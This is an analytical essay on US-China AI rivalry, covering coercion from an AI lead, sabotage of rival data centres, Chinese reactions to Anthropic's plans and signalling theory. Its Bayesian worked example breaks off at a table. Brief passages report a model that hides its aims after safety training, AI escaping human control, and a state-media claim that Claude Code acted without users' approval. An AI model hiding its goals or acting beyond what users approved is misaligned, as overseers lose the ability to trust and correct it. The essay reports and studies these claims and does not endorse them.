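The early nuclear era suggests that a lead does not easily make a rival comply. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, a longer and clearer lead than the one Anthropic hopes for, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that period. Stalin evidently doubted that Washington would use the bomb over access to a city. A lead in AI would raise the same doubt unless it gave the coalition an option between doing nothing and starting a war. Cyberattacks might be one, although they also invite retaliation.

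How long the lead lasts may matter more than how large it is. If AI speeds up AI research as much as Anthropic expects, the gap could keep widening, leaving China no prospect of catching up. If the speedup is small, China would have the same capabilities a year or two later and could abandon any concession it had made under pressure.

### Why concede rather than wait or sabotage?

Beijing has a reason to wait out a temporary lead and a reason to act before a lead becomes permanent. Conceding is its best choice only if it thinks resistance would fail and trusts the coalition's promises.

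The best-known account of how a state might respond to a rival's lead is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any major power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it approach a monopoly on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The sabotage might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then move to open attacks on power supplies or data centres. Data centres are big, fragile and hard to hide, so they thought sabotage would be easy enough to deter anyone from trying for a monopoly. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

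Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accepted competition with China, and wanted the United States to track its own chips and make more of them at home. But they thought a bid for overwhelming superiority would provoke an attack. Amodei's original plan called for "robust military superiority", so if they are right, the plan becomes more dangerous as it gets closer to succeeding.

Their comparison with nuclear weapons is weak because a missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas an approaching AI breakthrough is not. A government might discover one too late to stop it, or attack because of a false alarm. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes this uncertainty central to its case against the race, arguing that neither country would be sure how close the other was and that either might consider attacking data centres as a precaution. It also quotes the last step of Amodei's bargain,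 in which adversaries give up competing, and predicts "a rude awakening" for people who believe in it.

China would have strong reasons not to attack American data centres openly. Iran's strikes on data centres in the Emirates showed that such sites are vulnerable, but an attack on one in Tennessee would risk war with a nuclear power. Secret interference with training runs is more likely because Beijing could deny it. It might only delay an American project, but that could give China enough time to catch up.

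Taiwan is another possible target. The *Cairo Review* essay warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to a decisive breakthrough with chips made there, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Bauschard cites a similar warning by the research group FP Analytics and says an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". But China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, according to Epoch AI. That gives Beijing a good economic reason to leave Taiwan's factories alone, unless it has already concluded that it will permanently lose access to the most important technology.

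China's actions since 2022 fit none of these scenarios exactly. It has invested in its own chips and, as the Cairo Review essay notes, restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals that Western manufacturers need. This brought results in November 2025, when China suspended its newest restrictions on rare earths for a year, and Washington suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Both governments had leverage, and both gave something up. This was a trade dispute, and the American lead in AI was only months long, so the episode doesn't prove that a two-year lead would have no effect. But it is the best available evidence of how Beijing reacts to being denied chips, and it doesn't show China moving towards Amodei's bargain.

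### If the leader can't control what it builds

The arguments so far depend on the winner of the race being able to control the AI it builds. Max Tegmark rejected this assumption in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that companies are closer to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) than to knowing how to control it. He defined AGI as AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. In his view, a race would make both countries less careful, and if either built an AGI it couldn't control, both would lose, whoever had been ahead. Tegmark called this a suicide race rather than an arms race, because the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser.

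The argument depends mostly on his view of the technical problem. He thinks current safety training teaches models not to say harmful things but doesn't change what the models are trying to achieve, so it might only produce a model that hides its aims. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory and other software, and says hardly anyone has studied how to control such combinations. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan.

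Tegmark proposed that governments allow any AI tool that meets national safety standards, as they do with medicines and aircraft. Before building AGI, developers would have to show with quantitative evidence that they could control it, just as an engine maker has to show that its engines almost never fail. He believed that the United States and China would each adopt such rules for their own protection and then press other countries to follow.

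Amodei accepts that AI could escape human control, but he argues that if democracies stopped developing it, less careful developers in China would continue and everyone would still face the danger. In his September 2026 essay, which Bauschard quotes, he wrote that Chinese projects would take risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". He would rather use a lead to gain time for safety work.

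The time gained might be far too short. Tegmark thought that humanity might have to wait another couple of decades for AGI, in which case two years would make little difference. Bauschard finds another inconsistency in Amodei's writing, where Amodei worries that AI systems will escape control but assumes, when discussing China, that they will obey whichever government owns them. A Chinese AGI that nobody controlled would be a disaster, but it would not give the Communist Party military dominance.

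Tegmark's alternative has difficulties too, because it requires Beijing to conclude for itself that AGI is dangerous and each government to be able to check that the other has stopped. He also wrote that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one, which understates China's own initiative, since Beijing announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. But if Chan is right that China is now more interested in practical uses, an American race for AGI could persuade it to pursue AGI more seriously.

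One reader replied to Tegmark that much of the dispute depends on whether people are more afraid of losing control of AI or of living under a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. Someone who thinks the dictatorship is more likely may reasonably accept a greater risk of losing control. That explains why Amodei and Tegmark can agree about much of the danger and still recommend opposite policies.

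### Do talks go better from ahead?

Anthropic wrote in *2028* that talks on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States has a large lead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue nearly the opposite. They compare the competition to a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the beginning, should run. But if both start together, they should agree to cancel the race if they can, giving up the chance of the prize to avoid the risk of being shot.

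Goldstein and Salib then consider the objection that the AI race has no fixed finish, and that being far ahead may be worth disproportionately more than being slightly ahead. In their example, a country with AI 5% better than its rival's might gain 5% more of the world's output, while one with AI 10% better might gain 20%. A country that is already winning then has good reason to speed up, but two nearly equal countries do not, because a small lead is worth little and the other side can match it.

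Anthropic's argument is about how much influence the United States would have over the terms of an agreement, while Goldstein and Salib's is about how much each side would want one. Both could be right, which would complicate Anthropic's case, because a large lead would strengthen the American negotiating position while giving Washington less reason to negotiate. If AI were helping to build better AI, the gains that the United States would give up by stopping to negotiate would also grow every month.

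On the other hand, near-equals may find it hard to trust each other. If the two countries are a month apart, a rival that cheats could be ahead before anyone notices. A country with a year's lead could survive being deceived, so it could risk taking the first step. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control for both governments, and the world's best models. Each country could then worry less about what the other was doing elsewhere. They point to inspections under New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, as proof that rivals can check on one another. But that treaty covered missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than training runs, and the checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

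How much leverage matters also depends on the subject of the talks. Both countries would suffer if an AI system escaped control or helped terrorists make a biological weapon, so neither should need much pressure to discuss these dangers. Leverage matters more if Washington wants Beijing to give up something it would rather keep, such as its freedom to compete.

The best historical example for Anthropic's side is the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987. The Soviet economy was falling behind, and Moscow agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to American pressure and how much to Gorbachev's own ideas. In either case, he could safely give up more missiles because he kept thousands of long-range warheads to deter an attack. China might find concessions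 easier if it had the same assurance. But Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could locate nuclear submarines, and if the coalition had that ability first, China's submarines would be at risk.

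## How do the plans look from Beijing?

Chinese officials, newspapers and scholars mostly describe the American proposals as an attempt to hold China back, but they disagree about the motive, and many also want to work with the United States on AI safety. It matters who is speaking. Ministries speak for the government, while state newspapers follow the Communist Party's line, often in harsher language than diplomats use. Scholars have more freedom to disagree, but they too work under censorship, and newspapers that interview them choose which remarks to print.

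The best-documented statements date from September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown that would preserve the American lead. We have not checked whether any Chinese official had by then replied directly to Altman's op-ed, OpenAI for Countries or Anthropic's *2028*, so it would be wrong to assume Beijing ignored them.

China's Foreign Ministry had objected to the idea behind these plans, though in response to Vice President JD Vance rather than a company. In February 2025, Vance warned a summit in Paris against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes". Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, replied that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological differences" and politicising trade and technology, according to PTI's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*. A month later, OpenAI asked Washington to draw such a line by putting China in a tier of countries that would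 get no democratic AI.

### What officials said in September 2026

Of the several Chinese statements that appeared within a week, two were about something other than Amodei's essay, which came out on 12 September.

| Date | Who | Subject | A reply to Amodei? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | Commerce Ministry | American accusations about distillation | No, it came three days before his essay |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin, minister of state security | The dangers of AI to China | No, it doesn't mention the slowdown proposals |
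| 13 September | *Global Times*, a state newspaper | Amodei's essay | Yes |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun, Foreign Ministry | Calls for a slowdown and warnings about China | Yes, in answer to a reporter |
| 14 September | *China Daily*, a state newspaper | The proposals of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk | Yes |

Guo said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI and benefit nobody, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *狠踩大陸AI發展？* (2026) that he was answering a Reuters reporter, who had mentioned Musk by name. In the answer it printed, Guo named no American executive and took no position on whether AI should slow down, which left the government free to discuss a slowdown later.

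On 8 September, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry replied in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too. It accused Washington of treating the interests of a few companies as matters of national security, and objected to user agreements that exclude whole regions. Anthropic, for example, refuses to serve companies under majority Chinese ownership wherever they are based.

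The ministry both denied the accusation and defended the practice, as it had in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, after Americans accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling their models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The two positions are consistent if Chinese companies distil American models but less than Washington alleges. The charge of double standards is weaker, because Chinese developers publish many of their models for others to reuse, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on theirs.

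The ministry ended by saying that China was willing to discuss AI in the talks that Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed to hold, but would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies. Anthropic's *2028* treats action against distillation as a way to protect a lead over China and doesn't list retaliation among the drawbacks.

### The security minister's essay

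Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence and catches spies at home. His essay appeared in a magazine managed by China's internet regulator. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) called it one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses the dangers of AI, and found no sign that he had timed it to coincide with the American proposals.

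Chen worried most about the party's hold on power. He warned that hostile forces could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours and divide society. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of a fake video of Xi making an announcement he never made, according to Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă*, which relays a *New York Times* report. Chen also feared that foreign spies would use AI to collect state and trade secrets, and that AI would make cyberattacks on vital infrastructure much cheaper. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

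Chen, much like the ministries, warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to control technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. He wanted China to develop AI faster and supervise it more closely. In *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a translation published by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls for self-reliance, the mobilisation of resources nationwide, and security as a "baseline requirement". According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wanted China to quickly set up a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks.

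The essay was not a reply to Amodei, but it shows how officials responsible for the party's security would probably react to parts of his plan. Amodei has suggested giving people under autocracies AI services that their governments can't block, and using AI to help democratic intelligence agencies weaken autocracies from within. He sees the first as help for citizens, but Chen would see it as the kind of political attack the essay describes.

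The two men therefore mean different things by AI safety, though both include cyberattacks. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told *The New York Times* that Beijing treats safety talks as a contest with an adversary and would never give up political security or control of its data for an agreement. Other Chinese officials share more of Amodei's concerns. On the day Guo complained of fearmongering, the country's standards body published an updated AI safety framework. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, the body said AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, and that the risk of this escaping human control needed monitoring.

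### The "Cold War playbook"

The *Global Times* responded to Amodei within a day in an editorial, *瞄准中国AI！* (2026). It agreed that rapid progress in AI creates real dangers for everyone, but called his essay a "Cold War playbook" that used talk of safety to disguise measures against China. The three measures it listed were banning sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping distillation, and protecting model weights from theft. It said Amodei wanted to cut off China's supplies and gain a lead, then offer to negotiate a joint slowdown on conditions. The editorial linked this to Pax Silica, Washington's supply-chain group, and argued that shutting out a supplier as large as China would make AI harder to control.

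The editorial was right about the order of events. A news report in the same paper quoted Amodei's prediction that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. But the editorial was wrong to say that Amodei wanted to exclude China from global governance, because he wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, as Global Times itself reported. It is also odd to call protecting model weights containment, since nobody in China has a right to stolen weights. The headline blamed America's "tech right", a label that fits Musk better than Amodei, whose company had spent the summer in a public dispute with the Trump administration.

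*China Daily*, which is written in English for foreign readers, ran a milder but broader editorial. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it accused the three American executives of acting together to slow China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. It also said that restrictions had spread from chips to software because the chip controls had failed. That overstates the failure, given how much less compute China has. The editorial ended by supporting talks on dangers that neither country could manage alone.

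It compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The comparison fits even better with the coalition Amodei had proposed in June, in which democracies would write the standards and others could join by meeting them. China has accepted such terms before. It negotiated for 15 years to join the World Trade Organization in 2001, and took on some obligations that the founding members never had. It did so because access to foreign markets was worth a great deal, but membership didn't require the Communist Party to change how it polices its citizens.

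Other articles in the *Global Times* denied that the American debate about slowing down mattered much. Experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) argued that Amodei and opponents of a moratorium, such as House Speaker Mike Johnson, both wanted to contain China. Both sides do want to stay ahead, but only Amodei proposes to use some of the lead to work on safety and to seek an agreement with Beijing, which ought to matter to a government that says it wants talks. The experts in Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) mainly argued that winning the AI race would not protect the winner from AI's dangers. Max Tegmark had said much the same to Amodei two years earlier.

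State media had been attacking Anthropic before the essay. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, accused Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, of collecting data without users' consent and acting without their approval. China's industry ministry had already warned about the tool. Yuyuan Tantian's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) concluded that Washington could not credibly talk about safety limits while tolerating such behavior, and asked who should define those limits for frontier models. The same question would apply to a coalition that wrote common safety rules without China.

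### Rivalry, profit or belief?

The *Global Times* news report quoted three people outside government. Xiang Ligang, a veteran commentator on telecoms, found Amodei's argument hostile and contradictory because Amodei wanted China's cooperation and also wanted to slow its progress. The two aims aren't strictly contradictory, since the United States signed arms treaties with the Soviet Union during the Cold War while refusing to sell it advanced computers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute put the difficulty better when she asked what cooperation on frontier safety would consist of if China couldn't get the compute to work at the frontier.

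Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on robotics and other physical AI at an institute in Shenzhen, once worked with Amodei. He argued that AI companies gain in the short term by making the technology seem more powerful, mysterious and dangerous than it is, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure, which raises their valuations and makes it harder for competitors to enter the market. Liu still thought the long-term risks were serious. He wanted rules that would keep humans in control of AI, whoever developed it, rather than rules about who may develop it.

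Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, focused on competition from Chinese open-weight models. In her view, Amodei wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American models to protect his company's advantage. Chinese models do threaten his business. They made up 41% of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, and some can handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks tracked by one measurement firm at a fifth of the cost of American models, according to figures from *Fortune* that Kumari cites.

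Self-interest doesn't explain everything Anthropic does, though. It turns away Chinese customers and campaigns against chip sales by Nvidia, whose products it needs. *起底Anthropic（一）*, the first part of a hostile series published by the Hong Kong news site HK01 in November 2026, also concluded that business logic couldn't explain this, and that ideology drove the company. It quoted Amodei's hopes for an "eternal 1991" and his warning about a "bipolar" world as evidence that he wanted America to rule alone. Much of the article is a conspiracy theory about the effective altruism movement, but both quotations come from Amodei's essays.

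These explanations lead to different conclusions about whether China could do a deal. A company that wanted only profit might be satisfied with market access and better protection for its models, but a company or government that believed democracy must prevail would want more.

In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) thinks Chinese analysts underestimate the role of sincere belief. They follow the same American blogs and papers as their counterparts in Washington, but look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot. When she explained Amodei's reasoning to a Chinese acquaintance who works closely with AI researchers, he found it too simple to be plausible. Zhang takes Amodei at his word and thinks the analysts miss a real division in America.

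Engineers have reacted more angrily. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal blog in September that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he was staying at DeepSeek because he wanted the best AI to be cheap and open to everyone. The post went viral, Chinese business media covered it sympathetically, and most online comments supported him. This reaction is a poor measure of what Chinese engineers think in general, but it worried Zhang because engineers are the people in China who know the American AI community best, and they were starting to see it as simply anti-Chinese.

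Academic articles are calmer. Lu and Cai (2025), in *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, describe American policy under Trump as a mixture of systematic sanctions, rebuilt alliances and less concern for ethics. They still see considerable room to cooperate on safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of AI weapons. They suggest different rules for different fields, with crisis management for security and joint work on risks. Cai and Wang (2026), in *从技术到权力*, discuss Washington's AI export programme as part of a strategic shift from technology to power. Both articles are mainly about the US government, which suggests that Chinese scholars pay at least as much attention to US officials as to company essays.

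Scholars are closer to the official line on distillation. Fudan CGAIG's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) called distillation a widely accepted industry technique. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had set up a joint mechanism to counter it, despite being fierce competitors. Anthropic recommends sharing information this way as a defence against fraud. To scholars in Shanghai, three dominant companies coordinating with their government's support could look more like a cartel.

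### The coalition through a security analyst's eyes

Chinese comments seldom discuss the coalition's details. A security analyst in Beijing who studied Amodei's 2024 and 2026 proposals together with Anthropic's *2028* would find many reasons for alarm and a few openings.

| Part of the plan | Why it might alarm Beijing | What might reassure it |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips and chipmaking equipment | The controls already exist, and nobody has said when they would end | Amodei said he didn't want to deny China AI's benefits in medicine and science |
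| Mutual defence | Members would defend one another against adversaries' AI | Members would not have to fight for one another |
| Isolating countries that stay out | Every new member could cost China a partner | The whole world could eventually join |
| Rejecting AI-powered repression | The party relies on surveillance and censorship | Members would keep authority over their own affairs |
| AI services that autocracies can't block | They could help citizens to remove the party | Nothing in the plan |
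| Talks on AI safety | Anthropic wants to hold them when America is far ahead | Both countries face some of the same dangers |

The alarming parts of the plans are more concrete than the reassuring ones, because the controls are already in force and the offer of membership has no details. An analyst in Beijing whose job is to prepare for the worst would give more weight to the controls.

The history of Cold War export controls would add to the analyst's doubts. The United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep strategic goods from communist countries. After the Korean War began, they applied tighter limits to China than to the Soviet Union, until Britain dropped the extra limits in 1957 because it wanted the trade. In the 1980s Washington relaxed its controls on China, which was still a one-party state but had become a useful partner against Moscow. The analyst could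 conclude that allies tire of embargoes, and that being useful to Washington matters more than having the right political system. If so, giving up AI-powered repression might not be enough to get the chip controls lifted.

Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" would sound especially bad in Beijing. The Soviet Communist Party lost power that year and its country broke up, and Chinese Communist Party officials have studied the collapse ever since to avoid the same fate. Amodei's idea of an AI version of Srđa Popović would sound even worse, because Popović went on from the Serbian uprising to train activists in other countries. Chinese officials call such uprisings "colour revolutions" and blame them on Western governments.

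Mutual defence would raise the question of whether members would defend Taiwan. The coalition needs the island's chip factories, so Taiwan would have to join or cooperate closely with it. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and objects to any arrangement that treats it as a separate state, let alone one that helps defend it. Amodei proposed much less than an alliance, but an analyst might expect the commitment to grow once members shared intelligence and built drones together.

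A more optimistic analyst could point out that the terms have softened since 2024 and might no longer require elections. China could also test the offer by asking what standards it would have to meet and who would decide whether it had met them. If Amodei had no answer, Beijing would have lost nothing and could tell other countries that the offer was not a real one.

OpenAI's plan threatens the party less than Amodei's does because it includes little about changing how China is governed, so Chen Yixin would probably worry more about Amodei's. But OpenAI's plan is a greater threat to Chinese companies such as Huawei, whose chips it proposes to ban.

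### China's alternative

China began making its own offer to other countries well before these disputes. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. The plan called for shared computing infrastructure, cross-border open-source communities, common standards, safety rules, help for developing countries and a central role for the United Nations. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai.

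In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told a UN meeting that all countries should have the right to develop AI, and to participate, make decisions and benefit equally (*Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). The following June, China Daily reported that the Foreign Ministry was still advocating the cooperation organisation and had said AI was "not the exclusive preserve of major powers". Xi himself promoted global cooperation at a conference in Shanghai in July (Ng and Chan, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, 2026).

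China's offer has attractions for countries that would have to accept other people's rules to join an American coalition, because it requires no particular political system and promises an equal say. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) also argues that separate national rules would burden companies with conflicting standards. Amodei makes a similar argument for compatible rules, but only among coalition members.

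However, equality between governments does not protect people whose own government uses AI against them. China's proposals rest on sovereignty, so a country could censor and spy on its citizens without breaking any common rule. Amodei's standard on repression is meant to prevent this. A compromise would be hard to find, because much of what Chinese police and censors do would violate any rule that satisfied him.

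China also offers practical help. In September 2024, it co-hosted a meeting with Zambia at the United Nations to announce a plan for developing countries that covers infrastructure, training, data and safety. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to Geopolitechs. China has few advanced chips to spare, so its strongest offer is open-weight models. The *Global Times* claims that Chinese models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times. That figure probably includes many repeated and automated downloads, but companies such as Airbnb and Siemens have experimented with Chinese models.

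Generosity is only part of China's motive for sharing its AI. The aims of its "AI Plus" programme, a government plan for spreading AI through the economy, include open-source technology and aid to developing countries. Developers who learn to build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and equipment. OpenAI and Microsoft expect American exports to work the same way. *The Economist* has called China's open-source AI a trap, according to a Chinese state broadcaster's question in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*.

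Beijing might also change its mind about openness. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the hosts asked whether Xi's commitment would last and whether the government could stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Their scenarios ranged from letting companies release what they liked to full nationalisation. Chen's essay gives the government a reason to be stricter, because China's enemies could also use an open model to find software vulnerabilities. If Beijing restricted releases, other countries could keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get newer ones.

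### How far to trust the Chinese complaints

The *Global Times* is a state newspaper and exists partly to support government policy. It quotes only critics of Amodei's essay, which shows what the party wants to emphasise but not how Chinese experts divide on the question. It also took sceptical remarks from the BBC and *The Atlantic*, so some of the seemingly Chinese criticism is Western. The academic articles and the new safety framework are better evidence that some people in China take the shared dangers seriously.

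The Chinese government also gains from appearing threatened. Foreign pressure helps it justify subsidies for domestic chips, and Chen used the danger from American AI to argue for stricter party control of the technology. China can also more easily recruit countries that fear exclusion if it looks like a victim of exclusion itself. It complains about closed systems, yet it blocks ChatGPT, censors its own chatbots and has discouraged its companies from buying the H200 chips that Washington agreed to sell them.

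Beijing may also try to influence the argument secretly. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that accounts linked to China had used its models to interfere in American debates about AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) called China an "extraordinarily influential force" in the dispute over data centres. Evidence of a campaign can't show that it had that much influence, because people had local reasons to oppose data centres anyway. OpenAI needs more data centres and benefits if the public associates its opponents with Beijing.

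China wanted to lead in AI before any of these proposals existed. In July 2017, the State Council adopted a plan to match the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That was five years before the broad American chip controls and seven before Altman's op-ed. Amodei can fairly say that the rivalry would exist even if he and Altman had written nothing, and that China would have tried to catch up even if it could have bought all the chips it wanted.

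The 2017 plan doesn't show whether China sought dominance over other countries or only the wealth and status of a technological leader, which the United States also wants. Outside pressure has since changed how China pursues its goal, because the chip controls have pushed its companies towards Huawei.

The "Cold War" label also deserves some caution. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the arguments for the comparison and finds many ways to challenge it. One difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union traded very little, whereas American and Chinese companies still depend on each other's minerals, components and customers. But the *Global Times* had some basis for the comparison, because Amodei himself had drawn on Atoms for Peace and the events of 1991.

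## When can a rival believe reassurance from a company that wants to outpace it?

A rival has good reason to believe a company's reassurance if a hostile company would be unlikely to give it, or if the rival can check it without trusting the company. Most of what Amodei and Anthropic have said about their peaceful aims meets neither condition. Their plans to outpace China make reassurance harder but not impossible. Beijing probably learns more from the US government's actions than from a company's publications.

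### The fear of being exploited

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) asked when states can escape the trap that Herz had named. He began with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to go after the rabbit first. For states, catching the stag means disarming together, and chasing the rabbit means staying armed.

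Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that one surprise could ruin has to react to the first ambiguous sign of danger, while a state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. He added that a state that makes itself safe by becoming much stronger than others also becomes more able to exploit them.

If the coalition gained a long lead in AI, it could trust Beijing at little risk, but Beijing would have to trust the coalition just when China was least able to protect itself. Around 1960, some American defence analysts argued that both superpowers would benefit if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, because a less vulnerable rival is easier to reassure. An AI that could find China's nuclear submarines would make China more vulnerable and therefore harder to reassure.

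Governments often overlook the dilemma because they know their own intentions and assume that everyone else does too. Jervis quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a Senate hearing in 1949 that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Acheson said that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be evidence of guilt. Americans who think the AI coalition is obviously defensive could easily interpret Chinese objections the same way.

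According to Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, Amodei makes a more basic mistake, because his January 2026 essay doesn't discuss the security dilemma at all. The left-wing magazine argues that his hostility to China makes an arms race more likely, and says the word "entente" recalls 1914. It also objects that he treats "autocratic" as if it meant "aggressive", when a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries.

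The criticism is largely fair. Amodei has considered how a country might retaliate if it faced conquest, but in his plans he gives little attention to the possibility that China wants only safety and would arm itself because of the coalition. He moves quickly from how the Communist Party treats Chinese citizens to what it would do abroad.

But *Current Affairs* doesn't show that China mainly wants security, and its argument depends on that. It compares China's record of using force with America's much longer one, but doesn't mention Taiwan. Jervis himself warned against seeing the security dilemma everywhere. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an unnecessary conflict that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

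### What a costly signal has to cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking, or sink costs by doing something expensive at the start, such as mobilising troops. An AI company could tie its hands with a contract or a change to its charter, and sink costs by giving up revenue.

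An expensive act reassures a rival only if a hostile company would lose more by it than a peaceful one would. Anthropic already gives up money over China by turning away Chinese-owned customers and campaigning against sales there by Nvidia, whose chips it needs. These costly signals make its wish to outpace China more believable, but they do nothing to show goodwill.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that two trustworthy players can reassure each other if trustworthy players in general are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He used the theory to explain Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War.

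Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain a version of Kydd's model in which two states meet twice. If very little is at stake in the first meeting, a hostile state will cooperate too, so that it can cheat later when there is more to gain. If too much is at stake, even a peaceful state won't risk cooperating. Between these extremes, only a peaceful state will cooperate. Kydd concluded that this middle range always exists, however little the two states trust each other at first. With less trust, the first meeting has to have lower stakes.

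An AI company probably can't prove anything by attending a safety conference with Chinese researchers. Almost no company would go so far as to halt all work on frontier models while Chinese companies continued. Helping Chinese software makers fix vulnerabilities that an American model had found might be a workable step between these. A government that planned to attack Chinese networks would want to keep those vulnerabilities secret, so sharing them would mean giving up something that a purely defensive government wouldn't miss.

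A long lead makes reassurance harder to believe. A country two years ahead can pause for three months without much risk, whatever its intentions, so Beijing would learn little from such a pause. The same pause would be much more convincing from a country only four months ahead, but that country would be less willing to offer it. Anthropic's argument that a large lead helps safety talks is therefore only half right, because a large lead makes concessions easier for Americans to offer but also less convincing.

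Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, was more pessimistic than Kydd. He argued that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither kind has the advantage. AI fails the first condition in computer security, because the same model can find weaknesses for defenders to repair or attackers to exploit. To reassure a rival while keeping the model for defense, a coalition could only limit who used it and for what, and a rival would find those limits harder to observe than tank divisions leaving Eastern Europe.

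### A worked example

A small calculation shows how a plan to get ahead affects later reassurance. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the coalition only seeks security and a 0.6 chance that it seeks domination. The coalition then publishes a "lead first" plan. Suppose 50% of security-seekers would do this, out of fear of China, and 90% of domination-seekers would. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the coalition only seeks security, now that Beijing has seen the plan:

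(0.4 × 0.5) ÷ (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.20 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 0.27

After announcing its plan to stay ahead, the coalition can try to reassure China with a pledge of peaceful intentions, which requires little sacrifice, or with an act that requires a substantial one. The act is more credible because few coalitions seeking domination would do it, while almost any coalition would make the pledge.

| What Beijing sees | Chance that a security-seeker does it | Chance that a domination-seeker does it | Beijing's trust afterwards |
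|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | | 0.40 |
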